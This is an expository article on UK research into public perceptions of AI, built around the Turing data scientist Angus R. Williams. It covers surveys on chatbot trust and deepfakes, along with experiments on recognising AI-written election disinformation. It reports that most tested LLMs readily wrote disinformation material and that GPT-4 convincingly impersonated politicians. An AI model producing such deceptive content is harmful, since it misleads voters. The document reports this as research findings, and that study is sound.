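# Angus R. Williams, his Alan Turing Institute colleagues and research on British public perceptions of AI

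## Williams's work at the Turing and who wrote the surveys

Angus R. Williams is a data scientist who has worked on online safety at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). The institute was founded in 2015 and is based at the British Library in London. Since late 2022 its researchers have surveyed the British public on whether they worry about AI, trust it and want laws to control it. They have also run experiments that test what people can do, such as telling a machine's writing from a person's. Williams led a set of these experiments, on false stories at election time. His colleagues wrote the surveys, but several of them also co-authored the experiments, so it is easy to credit Williams with the surveys by mistake.

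### Career and papers

An undated speaker page from The Alan Turing Institute lists Williams as a senior data scientist in the online safety team. The team was part of the public policy programme. Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, directed the programme until June 2025, according to Pearson's interview with her. Williams worked on the Online Harms Observatory, a project to track harmful content on the internet, and on "data-centric" AI, an approach that aims to get better results by improving the examples a model learns from. He has a master's degree in computer science with innovation from the University of Bristol, where he wrote his dissertation on misinformation and AI.

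Two of his papers deal with abuse of public figures. In *DoDo Learning*, Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested whether software trained to spot abuse of one group can also spot abuse of another. This matters because people have to label thousands of messages by hand to train the software, which is expensive and can be distressing. The team gathered 28,000 tweets aimed at footballers and members of parliament (MPs), split equally between men and women, and had people mark each one as positive, neutral, critical or abusive. Software trained on tweets to men did just as well on tweets to women, but software trained on tweets to footballers did clearly worse on tweets to MPs. The variety of examples also mattered more than the number. Training on 3,000 examples from all four groups gave a score of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and using 12,000 raised it only to 0.73.

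Burke-Moore, Williams and Bright (2024), in *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse*, used software of this kind to analyse 45.5 million tweets to 4,602 MPs, footballers and journalists. MPs received the most abuse in total, but journalists were the most likely to receive it once the researchers accounted for other differences between the groups.

Williams also co-wrote papers about research tools. *Cheap Learning* (Castro-González, Chung and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for social scientists to classify text when they have few labelled examples. One was to give instructions to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. This could be very accurate at very low cost, though the models had biases that researchers would need to check. Williams is the third author of *Prompto* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2024), which released free software for sending questions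 to many LLMs at the same time. Seven of the ten people behind the election experiments also worked on Prompto, and the papers on both first appeared in August 2024.

The newest paper Williams co-wrote is *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (February 2026). Robinson, Williams and colleagues had 22 LLMs place 23,228 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* on a scale from left to right, then compared a sample of the results with the judgements of more than 1,500 people in the UK. The paper still lists the Turing as Williams's affiliation.

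### Who wrote what

Only one study connects Williams to research on public perceptions of AI. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, published in *PLOS ONE* on 17 March 2025, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues tested whether LLMs will write disinformation (false information spread to deceive) and whether people can tell that a machine wrote it.

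Williams is first and corresponding author of the preprint, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024), but shares equal credit with five of the nine other authors: Liam Burke-Moore, Ryan Chan, Florence Enock, Federico Nanni and Tvesha Sippy. Jonathan Bright is also a co-author. The preprint credits Williams with seven of the nine kinds of contribution it lists, including the original idea, methods, writing and supervision, but not validation or funding.

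Enock, Sippy and Bright also worked on the surveys. In *Behind the Deepfake*, Sippy, Enock, Bright and Margetts (2024) asked people about deepfakes, which are images, videos or audio clips made or altered with AI so that they seem real. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked about the use of chatbots and trust in them. By then both gave Oxford as their affiliation (Margetts also the London School of Economics), and the Turing's part was a grant that helped to pay for the work. An earlier survey by Enock, Johansson, Bright and Margetts (2023), *Tracking Experiences of Online Harms and Attitudes Towards Online Safety Interventions*, was about online harm, not AI.

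The Turing also runs the Ada–Turing survey with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018. The survey has had two waves, each with its own report. The first report is the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). Margetts, Enock and Miranda Cross wrote it for the Turing with five people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, and three researchers at the London School of Economics contributed substantially. The second is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Roshni Modhvadia of that institute and Sippy wrote it, with input from Octavia Field Reid and Margetts.

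Sippy and Margetts, with Modhvadia, Oliver Bruff, Jorge Perez and Aditi Dutta, reanalysed the second wave's answers by respondents' politics in *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the 2025 *British Social Attitudes* report. The chapter is not a third survey, so where it agrees with the second Ada–Turing report, the two should count as one piece of evidence.

Williams is not an author of any known survey of public attitudes to AI, nor is he named in the acknowledgements of either Ada–Turing report, the deepfake survey or the chatbot survey. Margetts wrote or contributed to every survey above, but is not an author of the election study.

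### Random panels and volunteer panels

All four AI surveys go by the name "nationally representative". The phrase covers two quite different ways of finding people.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Where the respondents came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada–Turing, first wave | November and December 2022 | 4,010 | Kantar Public Voice, a probability panel |
| Ada–Turing, second wave | October and November 2024 | 3,513 | NatCen Opinion Panel, a probability panel |
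| Sippy and colleagues on deepfakes | May and June 2024 | 1,403 | Prolific, an opt-in panel; matched on age, gender and ethnicity |
| Enock and Margetts on chatbots | December 2025 | 2,002 | Prolific, an opt-in panel; matched on age, gender and region |

A probability panel is a pool of people whom a survey company has picked at random from the population and invited to join, so nobody can volunteer. For the first Ada–Turing wave, Kantar drew its sample from a panel of nearly 25,000 and interviewed about 250 people by telephone because they did not use the internet or preferred to talk. An online survey would have missed most of them. For the second wave, the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) invited a random 5,650 members of its panel, and 62% of them answered.

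Random selection lets researchers calculate how far chance alone is likely to have shifted a result. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give some answer, the true share in the population will lie within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p* in about 95 samples out of 100. For an even split among 3,513 people, that margin is 1.7 percentage points either way, or somewhat more in practice because some people's answers are weighted more heavily than others'.

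The responses are weighted because some kinds of people are less likely to reply, even when invitations are random. Statisticians correct for this by counting the people from those groups who do reply more heavily. In the first wave, 283 respondents had no qualifications, and after weighting they counted as 443, or about one and a half people each. This works as long as the people who answered resemble the similar people who didn't, which nobody can fully check. The 62% response rate also overstates participation a little, since it leaves out everyone who refused to join the panel.

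The small number of respondents from some groups is a separate problem. Only 90 of the 4,010 people in the first wave were Black, so the formula above gives a margin of about ten points either way for that group. The margins were wider in practice because each person answered questions about only nine of the survey's 17 uses of AI. In *How do people feel about AI?*, a set of slides on both waves, Modhvadia lists this loss of minority voices among the lessons of the first. The second wave therefore asked everyone about the same eight uses and deliberately recruited more Black and Asian people, more people on low incomes and more people with few digital skills.

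With an opt-in panel, by contrast, people sign up to a website and choose which of the open surveys to take, usually for a small payment. (The deepfake survey paid £1.05 for about seven minutes.) Prolific, the website used for both the deepfake and the chatbot surveys, can reserve places so that the final sample has the same mix of ages, genders and regions as the UK. This is quick, and the matching removes some errors. If young people use chatbots more than old people do, a sample with too many young people will overstate chatbot use, and matching on age corrects this.

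It does not correct for differences between people of the same age, gender and region. The 70-year-olds on Prolific have chosen to answer surveys on a website, and they have to stand in for all other 70-year-olds, including those whom Kantar could only reach by telephone. Enock and Margetts acknowledge this, and their figures show how much it can matter. Of their respondents, 59% had a university degree, against about 35% in the weighted first wave of the Ada–Turing survey. And 93% had used an LLM, compared with 40% in the second Ada–Turing wave and 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC published in February 2026.

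Some of the gap with the 40% is due to time, since a year passed between the two surveys and chatbots spread quickly. Time is a poor explanation for the 35-point gap with the BBC's figure. The formula for random samples gives the 93% a margin of error of about one point, but that margin means little when people have selected themselves. A bigger sample from the same website would reduce the margin without correcting the error from self-selection.

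The error probably affects other questions. In the same survey, people who used chatbots every week trusted them more and felt better about them than everyone else. A sample with too many users will therefore tend to make the public look more trusting and more positive about AI than it is. Comparisons within the sample, such as whether people trust chatbots more on health or on relationships, are more reliable because the same kind of people answer both questions. Enock and Margetts suggest reading their results as a description of how LLM users use the technology, and that seems right.

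### Asking people and testing them

Even with a good sample, a survey can produce poor answers if it asks people something about themselves that they can't judge. When a survey asks whether someone is worried about deepfakes, the reply doesn't need to be checked against anything, because the worry itself is what the researchers want to know about. Sippy and colleagues also asked whether people could spot a deepfake, and most said they were unsure. That result is useful, but it measures confidence rather than ability. The deepfake survey cites an experiment by Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) whose title makes this distinction: "People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can."

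Memory has the same weakness, because people who say they have seen a particular faked video may be thinking of a news report about it or of another video. Sippy and colleagues dealt with this by adding placebo items, which were fakes they had made up and nobody could have seen. The share of people who "remember" the placebos can be used to estimate how much to subtract from the figures for the real items.

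To find out what people can do, researchers have to set a task and compare the answers with something they already know. In Williams's election experiments, the team knew which texts came from a person and which from an LLM, so it could count how often readers mistook LLM text for human writing. The setting is artificial, though, because people who are asked whether a machine wrote a text are on guard in a way that people scrolling through their phones mostly aren't. Such a test also doesn't measure what people want, since someone who recognises none of the fakes may still have firm views on whether the government should regulate AI.

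Even when people are given a task, the results depend a lot on how researchers set it. In the *Question Time* study, Robinson and colleagues first showed people one argument at a time and asked whether it was political. Agreement was poor, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then showed other people two arguments together and asked which was more left-wing or, in a second version, more right-wing. The rankings from the two versions agreed at 0.89. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the pairs used only arguments that everyone had already called political, and the second figure compares whole rankings rather than individual people. But the difference fits a long line of psychological research in which people judge better when comparing two things than when rating one on its own.

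## Can people in the UK recognise AI-written election content?

Williams and colleagues gave people in the UK short pieces of election disinformation and asked them to label each one as written by a human or by AI. Readers labelled text from two of the 13 LLMs as human more often than they did text written by people. For the other 11, readers were right at least half of the time on average. The paper's main measure counts only one of the two mistakes readers can make, so this result is easy to miss.

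### How the experiments worked

The team ran three experiments between 2 March and 7 June 2024, each with 780 people. Two of them used a false accusation against an unnamed MP. In one, the social media posts took a left-wing point of view, and in the other a right-wing one. The third experiment used a false change to the date of a local election in London, again from a right-wing point of view. All three copied the stages of a disinformation campaign: a news story, a profile for a fake social media account, a post about the story and a reply agreeing with the post. (In a separate test, most of the LLMs wrote this kind of material when asked, and only three refused more than 10% of the requests in any category.)

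Each participant judged text from one randomly chosen LLM, so each model was assigned to about 60 people per experiment. At every stage, participants saw 15 items by that model and 15 by people, in random order, and labelled each one human or AI. Each person gave 120 labels in total. Each stage also had one attention check, and the team replaced anyone who failed.

Another group of researchers, who knew the subject but had no part in producing the AI text, wrote the human items. The study therefore compared the LLMs with researchers writing on request, not with professional propagandists.

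The information sheet in Williams and colleagues' preprint told participants that some of them might see AI content. Participants also saw 15 items by the same model together, which gave them a chance to notice repeated phrases. In two of the three experiments, people were more likely to label an AI item as human if it differed more from the model's other items, which is some evidence that they did notice. Someone who sees a single fake reply online has neither the warning nor the other items to compare it with.

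### What humanness measures

The paper's main measure is "humanness", the share of judgements in which people label AI text as human:

humanness = (AI items labelled human) / (all labels given to AI items)

This leaves out how people label the human items, and without that their accuracy can't be calculated. In an invented example, readers label 100 AI items and 100 human items. They label 62 of the AI items as human, so humanness is 62%, and 55 of the human items as human. They are right about 38 AI items and 55 human items, so their accuracy is (38% + 55%) / 2 = 46.5%, slightly worse than guessing at random.

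Now suppose that the same readers label 80 of the human items as human. Humanness is still 62%, but accuracy rises to (38% + 80%) / 2 = 59%. In general, if *h* is the share of AI items that people label human and *r* is the share of human items that they label human, then

accuracy = ((1 − *h*) + *r*) / 2 = 50% + (*r* − *h*) / 2

Accuracy falls below chance only when *h* is bigger than *r*. Whether *h* is above or below 50% doesn't matter, as these invented cases show:

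| AI items labelled human (humanness) | Human items labelled human | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 55% | 46.5% |
| 62% | 80% | 59% |
| 40% | 30% | 45% |

The second row is plausible. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), an experiment on text and images in social media posts, found that people tend to answer "human" when they are unsure. This tendency raises humanness without making people worse at telling AI content from human content.

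### What the experiments found

Nine of the 13 models had an average humanness above 50%. Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, had the highest at 62%, followed by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. The paper describes text from the nine models as "indiscernible" from human writing, which is too strong for most of them. Only Llama 3 and Gemini scored higher than the human text shown alongside theirs. For the other seven, readers labelled the human text as human at least as often as the AI text, so their accuracy was 50% or better by the formula above.

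The averages for Llama 2 and Gemma are misleadingly low because they include refusals to write the text, which anyone could recognise as AI. Without the refusals, both models would have been among the most convincing.

Average humanness across all models was 0.53 in the left-wing MP experiment, 0.48 in the right-wing MP experiment and 0.44 in the election-date experiment. Refusals probably explain part of the gap between the two MP experiments, since both models refused more often when asked for a right-wing view. The low election-date figure looks like a real difference in accuracy, because readers in that experiment were also the most likely to recognise the human text as human. Neither Llama 3 nor Gemini beat the human writers in that experiment.

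One explanation is that LLMs are worse at writing about local matters, but the readers also differed. The first two experiments drew on the whole UK and balanced left-wing and right-wing participants, whereas the third used only Londoners, about 75% of whom leaned left. About 75% of the Londoners also had a degree, compared with about 60% of participants in the other two experiments, and only 3% were 65 or over, compared with about 7%. Because the topic and the readers changed together, the experiments can't show which of them mattered. All three also included too few people aged 65 or over to tell us much about older voters.

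Participants' demographics and politics made little difference within each experiment. Gender and education had no significant effect on how often people labelled AI text as human. Age had a small effect only in the left-wing experiment, where being one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) older raised the odds of answering "human" by 8%. Being one standard deviation further to the right politically raised the odds by 8% and 12% in the two experiments with right-wing posts. For someone who would otherwise answer "human" half the time, a 12% rise in the odds means answering it about 53% of the time.

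Williams and colleagues take this as a sign that no group is much better at recognising AI text. The analysis can't quite support that, because it includes only the labels for AI items. Right-wing participants who found right-wing posts more believable, whether a person or AI wrote them, would produce the same result.

### Does AI text erode trust in human writing?

The paper also suggests that AI text may undermine trust in what people write, because the more often readers took AI text for human, the more often they took human text for AI. The correlation between the humanness of AI text and that of human text was −0.92.

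This very strong correlation could easily arise without any loss of trust. Suppose a reader expects half of the 30 items to be AI-written and uses each label 15 times. For every AI item they call human, they must call one human item AI. The two shares must then add up to 100%, and if every reader did this, the correlation would be exactly −1. Williams and colleagues accept that participants probably expected an even split and that this explains part of the result. Contrast could explain some of the rest, since human writing is easier to recognise next to a 2019 model's clumsy output than next to Llama 3's.

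Experiments that measure trust directly give different results. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg (who also worked on the election experiments) and colleagues (2026) studied how UK readers react to political paragraphs when nobody mentions AI. In one part, 802 readers each had 20p and could give some of it to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would receive triple that amount and could send some back, so giving more was a sign of trust. Readers gave about 1.6p more to writers whose paragraph came from an AI. In another part, with 7,996 readers, the AI paragraphs changed people's opinions by 1.4 points more than the human ones did, on a 100-point scale.

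Readers' suspicion seems to come more from thinking about AI than from reading AI-written text. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, found that readers who weren't told whether an LLM had helped often grew suspicious, even of text written entirely by people. Those who were told that an LLM had helped trusted the summary more. But in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a note saying that ChatGPT had written an article made readers think it was less accurate.

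AI might still damage trust in human writing by making people question everything they read. A correlation between two sets of labels from one sitting is weak evidence of this. Researchers would have to measure the same people's trust before and after long exposure to AI text.

### Imitations of *Question Time* speakers

The election experiments used anonymous posts, but a lot of recent disinformation in the UK attributes made-up statements to real politicians. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) found that Sir Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was the politician most often misrepresented. Many of the cases involving him showed an AI-generated Starmer announcing invented fines, charges or limits on personal freedom. The study could not measure whether this disinformation changed anyone's attitudes.

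Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, tested how believable such imitations are in writing. They took 520 answers from 112 public figures on *Question Time*, the programme that Robinson and colleagues also used. For each answer, they gave GPT-4 Turbo the question and the opening paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia page, and asked it to answer as that person. Then 948 people in Britain, recruited through Prolific to match the population, each judged eight answers on five-point scales, without knowing that AI had written any of them.

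There were three versions of the task, and each participant did one:

- **One answer at a time.** Participants saw a question, the speaker's name and either the real answer or the imitation. They rated how authentic, relevant and coherent it was.
- **Side by side.** They saw both answers together and compared them on the same qualities. They also judged whether the two had the same content.
- **With a biography.** They saw one answer and a short biography of the speaker, and rated how authentic the answer was. Some of them saw a real answer under the name of a randomly chosen wrong person.

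The imitations scored higher in all three. Herbold and colleagues measure each difference from 0, meaning no difference, to 1, meaning the imitation won every comparison that wasn't a tie. For authenticity, the difference was 0.55 with one answer at a time, 0.28 side by side and 0.25 with a biography. The differences for relevance and coherence were much larger, between 0.79 and 0.87.

Participants found real answers clearly less authentic under the wrong name. This condition is an important check because it shows that they were using some knowledge of who would say what, rather than simply believing whatever they were shown.

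The imitations succeeded partly for reasons that had little to do with how well they mimicked the speakers. The real answers were transcripts of people speaking live on television, without time to prepare, while the LLM's were tidy written paragraphs. Real speakers said things like "I think" far more often. They also dodged questions. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 pairs that participants had judged to differ in content, and found that only the LLM had answered the question in 14 of them, and only the real speaker in two.

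In another 13 of the 50 pairs, the LLM took a different position from the person it was imitating. Herbold and colleagues estimate that about 13% of all the imitations do this. This is more worrying than the ratings for coherence, since someone spreading disinformation would want a believable answer with the wrong opinion. But nobody told the LLM which position to take, so the study doesn't show whether people would believe an imitation that pushed a chosen agenda.

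It also doesn't measure recognition as Williams's experiments do, because participants judged whether a named person could have said something and never had to choose between human and AI. Although the paper came out in July 2026, its fieldwork took place in June 2024, within weeks of the election experiments, so it isn't evidence about newer models. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues had already reported the main results in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024).

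After the ratings, the participants answered questions about AI in public debate. Most doubted that AI could contribute anything valuable, but most supported its use if it was used openly. More than 85% wanted any use of AI to be disclosed, along with how the system was developed. Roughly equal numbers were for regulation, against it and undecided.

The researchers then revealed which answers the LLM had written and asked the same questions again. More than 90% of people did not change their views. Those who did tended to become more favourable to AI in debates and keener on regulating it. Of the 248 people who left a comment, 66 said the imitations were better than the real answers, and 39 were worried about deception.

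In a newer study, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), 1,800 people in the UK rated outreach by political campaigns as less acceptable when AI did it than when humans did. This was true whether the aim was to inform voters or to persuade them, though the gap was larger for informing. However, people were not significantly less willing to take part when AI did the outreach, so disapproval may not lead many of them to refuse.

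### Other tests of recognition

Recent studies have mostly found that people are poor at recognising AI text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that covered text, images and voices. In 17 of them, the researchers concluded that people did no better than chance or weren't reliably better. Text was the hardest to recognise, and only two of the 24 results for text were clearly above 50%.

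That last figure understates people's ability. To decide whether a result was clearly above chance, Ramos used the number of people in each study and ignored how many items each person judged. In one study, 17 readers of medical school applications were right 56% of the time. A sample of 17 has a margin of error of about 24 points either way, so almost no result could count as clearly above chance. In another, two raters of physical therapy applications identified AI statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and that didn't count either. The review shows that high accuracy is unusual, but not that most people are guessing.

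Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, conclude without qualification that people can't distinguish AI-written news articles from human-written ones, based on 2,318 judgements of text from six LLMs and from humans. This evidence is weak because about 98% of the items were AI-written, leaving fewer than 50 judgements of human text for comparison. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since it reports that 1,054 participants judged at least five items each, which would make more than 5,000 judgements.

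People do better in some conditions. In *A moral Turing test*, participants who earned a small bonus for each correct answer identified who had written a moral judgement 64% of the time with one older OpenAI model and 71% with its successor. Experience using LLMs also seems to help. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%, but people who used LLMs every day for writing recognised AI non-fiction with high accuracy. If that holds more widely, the British public may get better at recognising AI writing as more people use chatbots.

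In the election experiments, older models tended to have lower humanness scores, with a correlation of −0.82 between age and score. But GPT-4 passed as human less often than an older version of GPT-3.5, and the newer model's moral judgements were easier to identify than the older one's.

The instructions given to a model can matter more than its age. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI at the same time, then say which was the human. People picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like a particular kind of person, but picked GPT-4o, without such instructions, only 21% of the time. Here a score above 50% does mean that people did worse than chance, because they had to pick one of the two. Williams and colleagues did not try to improve their instructions in this way, so their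 results may understate how convincing even the 2024 models could be.

Software can now recognise AI text far better than most people can. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs and specialised detectors on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. The documents averaged about 750 words, though, so these results may not hold for a two-sentence post about a polling date.

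## What colleagues' surveys found on trust and concern

In December 2025, Enock and Margetts asked 2,002 UK adults whether they trusted information from chatbots. On most topics, about two-thirds trusted it at least somewhat. Most respondents were both enthusiastic and worried about chatbots. But they used chatbots far more than the country as a whole does, and a rough correction for that suggests the public is warier than the respondents were.

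### Trust in chatbots' answers

Enock and Margetts first defined AI chatbots for respondents, giving examples such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and excluding voice assistants such as Alexa. They then asked how much respondents trusted six sources of information: chatbots, an expert on the topic, friends and family, online search, newspapers and television, and social media. Respondents chose from four answers, ranging from "not at all" to "very much".

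Each person answered questions on two randomly chosen topics out of six. About 670 people therefore answered on each topic, including some who had never used a chatbot.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 24% |
| Climate change | 70% | 24% |
| Legal matters | 69% | 19% |
| Health | 67% | 18% |
| Elections | 63% | 16% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% |

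With groups of this size, chance alone can produce a gap of about five points between two topics, so the order of the top four means little. The drop for relationships is far too large to be due to chance. Most of the trust is also only moderate, since no more than a quarter of people trusted chatbots "very much" on any topic.

Respondents trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, and much more than social media. They trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots, except on climate change, where they trusted chatbots more than friends and family. The comparison with search is less clear because search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results, so someone who trusts "Google" may be trusting an LLM without thinking of it as one.

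Trust in chatbots was far more strongly linked to weekly use than to age, gender, education or politics. On health, weekly users' odds of trusting chatbots were 3.6 times those of everyone else. With 67% of all respondents trusting them on health, this works out to roughly 76% of weekly users and 47% of the rest. The survey can't show whether using chatbots makes people trust them or people who already trust them use them more.

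### Enthusiastic and worried at the same time

In the same survey, 77% of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots, and 70% agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks. These add up to 147%, so at least 47% must have agreed with both statements.

These answers are compatible, since a person can be glad of help with a letter to the council and still worry about what chatbots will do to schools. The wording also makes it easy to agree with both, because almost anyone can accept that a new technology has "possible" benefits and "potential" risks. Enock and Margetts also asked people to weigh the harms against the benefits on a slider from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). The average was 57, slightly on the positive side.

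In the second Ada–Turing wave, a year earlier, 63% thought LLMs were beneficial and 47% were concerned about them, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so their results don't show that enthusiasm and worry both rose sharply in a year. Wording makes a difference even within the Ada–Turing survey. When respondents saw a list of possible problems with LLMs, 66% ticked the loss of problem-solving and critical thinking skills, compared with the 47% who had called themselves concerned.

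Men were more positive than women, scoring about seven points higher on Enock and Margetts's slider after the researchers allowed for chatbot use, age, education and politics. Their odds of being worried were 29% lower, so if 75% of women were worried, about 68% of similar men would be. This result is fairly solid because the Ada–Turing survey, which had a random sample, also found men more favourable to nearly all the uses of AI it covered.

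Women's greater worry doesn't seem to come from doubts about accuracy, since men were significantly more likely than women to trust chatbots on only one topic, public services. Enock and Margetts suggest that women are more cautious because they suffer more from abuse involving technology. That is plausible, but they didn't ask people for their reasons.

### Does the sample stand for the country?

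No other recent UK survey comes close to the 93% of Enock and Margetts's respondents who had used an LLM.

| Survey | Fieldwork | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada–Turing, second wave | October and November 2024 | Had used an LLM for at least one listed task | 40% |
| Ipsos for the BBC | April and May 2025 | Had used generative AI | 58% |
| Ofcom | September to November 2025 | Use AI tools such as ChatGPT | 54% |
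| Enock and Margetts | December 2025 | Had ever used an AI chatbot | 93% |
| DSIT | November 2025 to March 2026 | Had used chatbot-type AI in the last three months | 56% |

Timing explains some of the differences. In surveys by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, the share of adults who had used AI tools rose from 23% in 2023 to 31% in *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025). *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) put it at 54% by autumn 2025, though Ofcom had changed its methods by then and warns that the trend is only indicative. Even if the Ada–Turing figure had grown by the same 23 points in a year, it would have reached 63%, 30 points short of 93%.

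The BBC's 58% figure came out in 2026, but Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* dates the fieldwork to April and May 2025, so growth could explain part of the gap there too. Ipsos also left out people over 75, the age group that uses AI least.

The best comparison is with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's survey, DSIT (2026), because it took place at about the same time. The department wrote to randomly chosen addresses, so nobody could volunteer, and it offered a paper form to people who didn't want to answer online. It received 30,698 usable responses. Only about one in five of the adults it approached took part, so this survey could also be inaccurate.

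DSIT counted only use in the last three months, whereas Enock and Margetts counted anyone who had ever tried a chatbot. Excluding people who had used a chatbot only once or twice, or who used one less than once a month, lowers Enock and Margetts's figure from 93% to 80%. The difference in wording therefore explains at most about 13 of the 37 points between the two surveys.

Enock and Margetts's sample had a disproportionate number of graduates, but this explains only a little of the remaining gap between the surveys. DSIT found that 75% of graduates had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 48% of people with other qualifications and 19% of those with none. If the country had the same share of graduates as the Prolific sample, DSIT's overall figure would rise only from 59% to about 64%. Even DSIT's graduates used AI less than the average Prolific respondent.

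Self-selection probably explains the rest. In the Prolific sample, 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. In DSIT's survey, which asked a different question, only 76% felt able to do most digital tasks without difficulty.

Weekly users of generative AI made up about 68% of Enock and Margetts's sample, but about 44% of the country by DSIT's figures (59% used generative AI, and three-quarters of those did so every week). This affects the results on trust and worry, because weekly users are much more positive. The last column below is an estimate based on Enock and Margetts's published results. It changes only the proportion of weekly users and keeps the answers of weekly users and everyone else the same.

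| Measure | In the sample | With 44% weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic about benefits | 77% | about 69% |
| Worried about risks | 70% | about 74% |
| Trust chatbots on health at least somewhat | 67% | about 60% |
| Average on the harms-to-benefits slider | 57 | about 52 |

With this correction, most people would still be enthusiastic and most would still be worried, but worry would be more common. The correction is probably too small, because it assumes that people on Prolific who rarely or never use chatbots think like those elsewhere, some of whom are hardly ever online. DSIT's respondents were also lukewarm, most often rating AI's impact on society 5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

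The results on age need especially careful reading because the two surveys differ. Among Enock and Margetts's respondents, older people were slightly more positive about chatbots and less worried than younger people who used them as much. In the Ada–Turing survey, people aged 65 and over were more likely than younger people to think that the concerns about LLMs outweighed the benefits. The difference may be partly because the Ada–Turing researchers didn't adjust for how much people used LLMs. Self-selection among older people on Prolific may also contribute.

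The surveys also differed widely on emotional support. In Enock and Margetts's survey, 31% of weekly users turned to chatbots for personal and emotional support at least occasionally, while in DSIT's survey only 10% of people who used generative AI ticked support with emotional or relationship issues. Enock and Margetts gave "help with important decisions" as an example of such support, which could cover choosing a mortgage, so the 31% may include people who don't confide in a chatbot.

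### Deepfakes in the summer of 2024

Sippy and colleagues surveyed 1,403 adults between 31 May and 5 June 2024, a few weeks before a general election. Half had seen a deepfake of a celebrity, and 34% had seen one of a politician. Fewer reported the more harmful kinds: 19% had come across deepfake pornography, and 9% had come across a fraudulent deepfake impersonating someone they knew. Men and younger people generally reported seeing more deepfakes.

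These figures leave out people who were completely fooled by deepfakes, and may include people who mistook a real video for a fake.

About 90% of respondents were concerned about the spread of deepfakes, far more than had seen anything harmful. Sippy and colleagues also asked about eight possible consequences. They give figures for seven, and concern ranged from 87% for effects on elections to 94% for child sexual abuse material. With concern so high for all of these, it is hard to tell from the answers which problems matter most to people.

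People's fears for themselves varied more. Sixty-one per cent were afraid of being the target of a deepfake scam, 50% of some other harmful deepfake (such as a clip of them saying something offensive), and 26% of deepfake pornography. Women were more afraid than men of all three, and the gap was widest for pornography. The results imply that about one in three women feared it, compared with just under one in five men.

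Only 17% of respondents felt confident they could spot a deepfake, while 17% thought they couldn't and 66% weren't sure. Yet 70% said they at least somewhat trusted online video and audio to be genuine.

Eight per cent had made a deepfake themselves. The question covered any face swap or voice clone, including those made for fun, so the figure is less alarming than it seems next to those on fraud and pornography. It is also an outdated guide to how many people have the tools. By the winter of 2025–26, 32% of DSIT's respondents had used AI in the previous three months to create or edit images, videos or music, though most of that won't have been deepfakes.

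### How the placebo items worked

When Sippy and colleagues asked about particular political deepfakes, they listed six that had circulated, including audio of Sir Keir Starmer swearing at his staff and an image of Rishi Sunak pouring a bad pint. They also listed five placebos, including a video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine.

On average, 9.1% of people said they had seen each real deepfake, and 3.5% said they had seen each invented one. The 3.5% must be mistakes or guesses. If people make the same mistakes about the real ones, then

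estimated true recall = 9.1% − 3.5% ≈ 5.7%

The rounded figures give 5.6%, so the 5.7% that Sippy and colleagues report is the corrected value. More than a third of the claims to have seen a real deepfake were probably false.

The 5.7% is the average share of the public who had seen any one of the six deepfakes. The share who had seen at least one could range from about 6%, if the same people had seen all six, to about 34%, if nobody had seen more than one.

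The method also can't correct for news coverage of the real deepfakes. Some people may have remembered reading about the Starmer audio without ever hearing it, and the invented deepfakes had no coverage that could cause the same mistake. The broader questions had no placebos, so the 50% for celebrities and the 34% for politicians are uncorrected.

### Newer evidence on deepfakes

Reported exposure has probably risen since then, although each survey asked a different question. Ofcom's *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (July 2024) found that 43% of people aged 16 and over had seen a deepfake in the previous six months. In the Ada–Turing survey that autumn, 58% of adults had encountered deepfakes, including 85% of those aged 18 to 24. At least a fifth weren't sure whether what they had seen was AI-generated.

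A survey of 514 adults by the consumer group Which? found that by March 2026, half of social media users believed they saw deepfake videos at least once a day. Some of those videos may have been real, since people may now suspect AI in real videos too.

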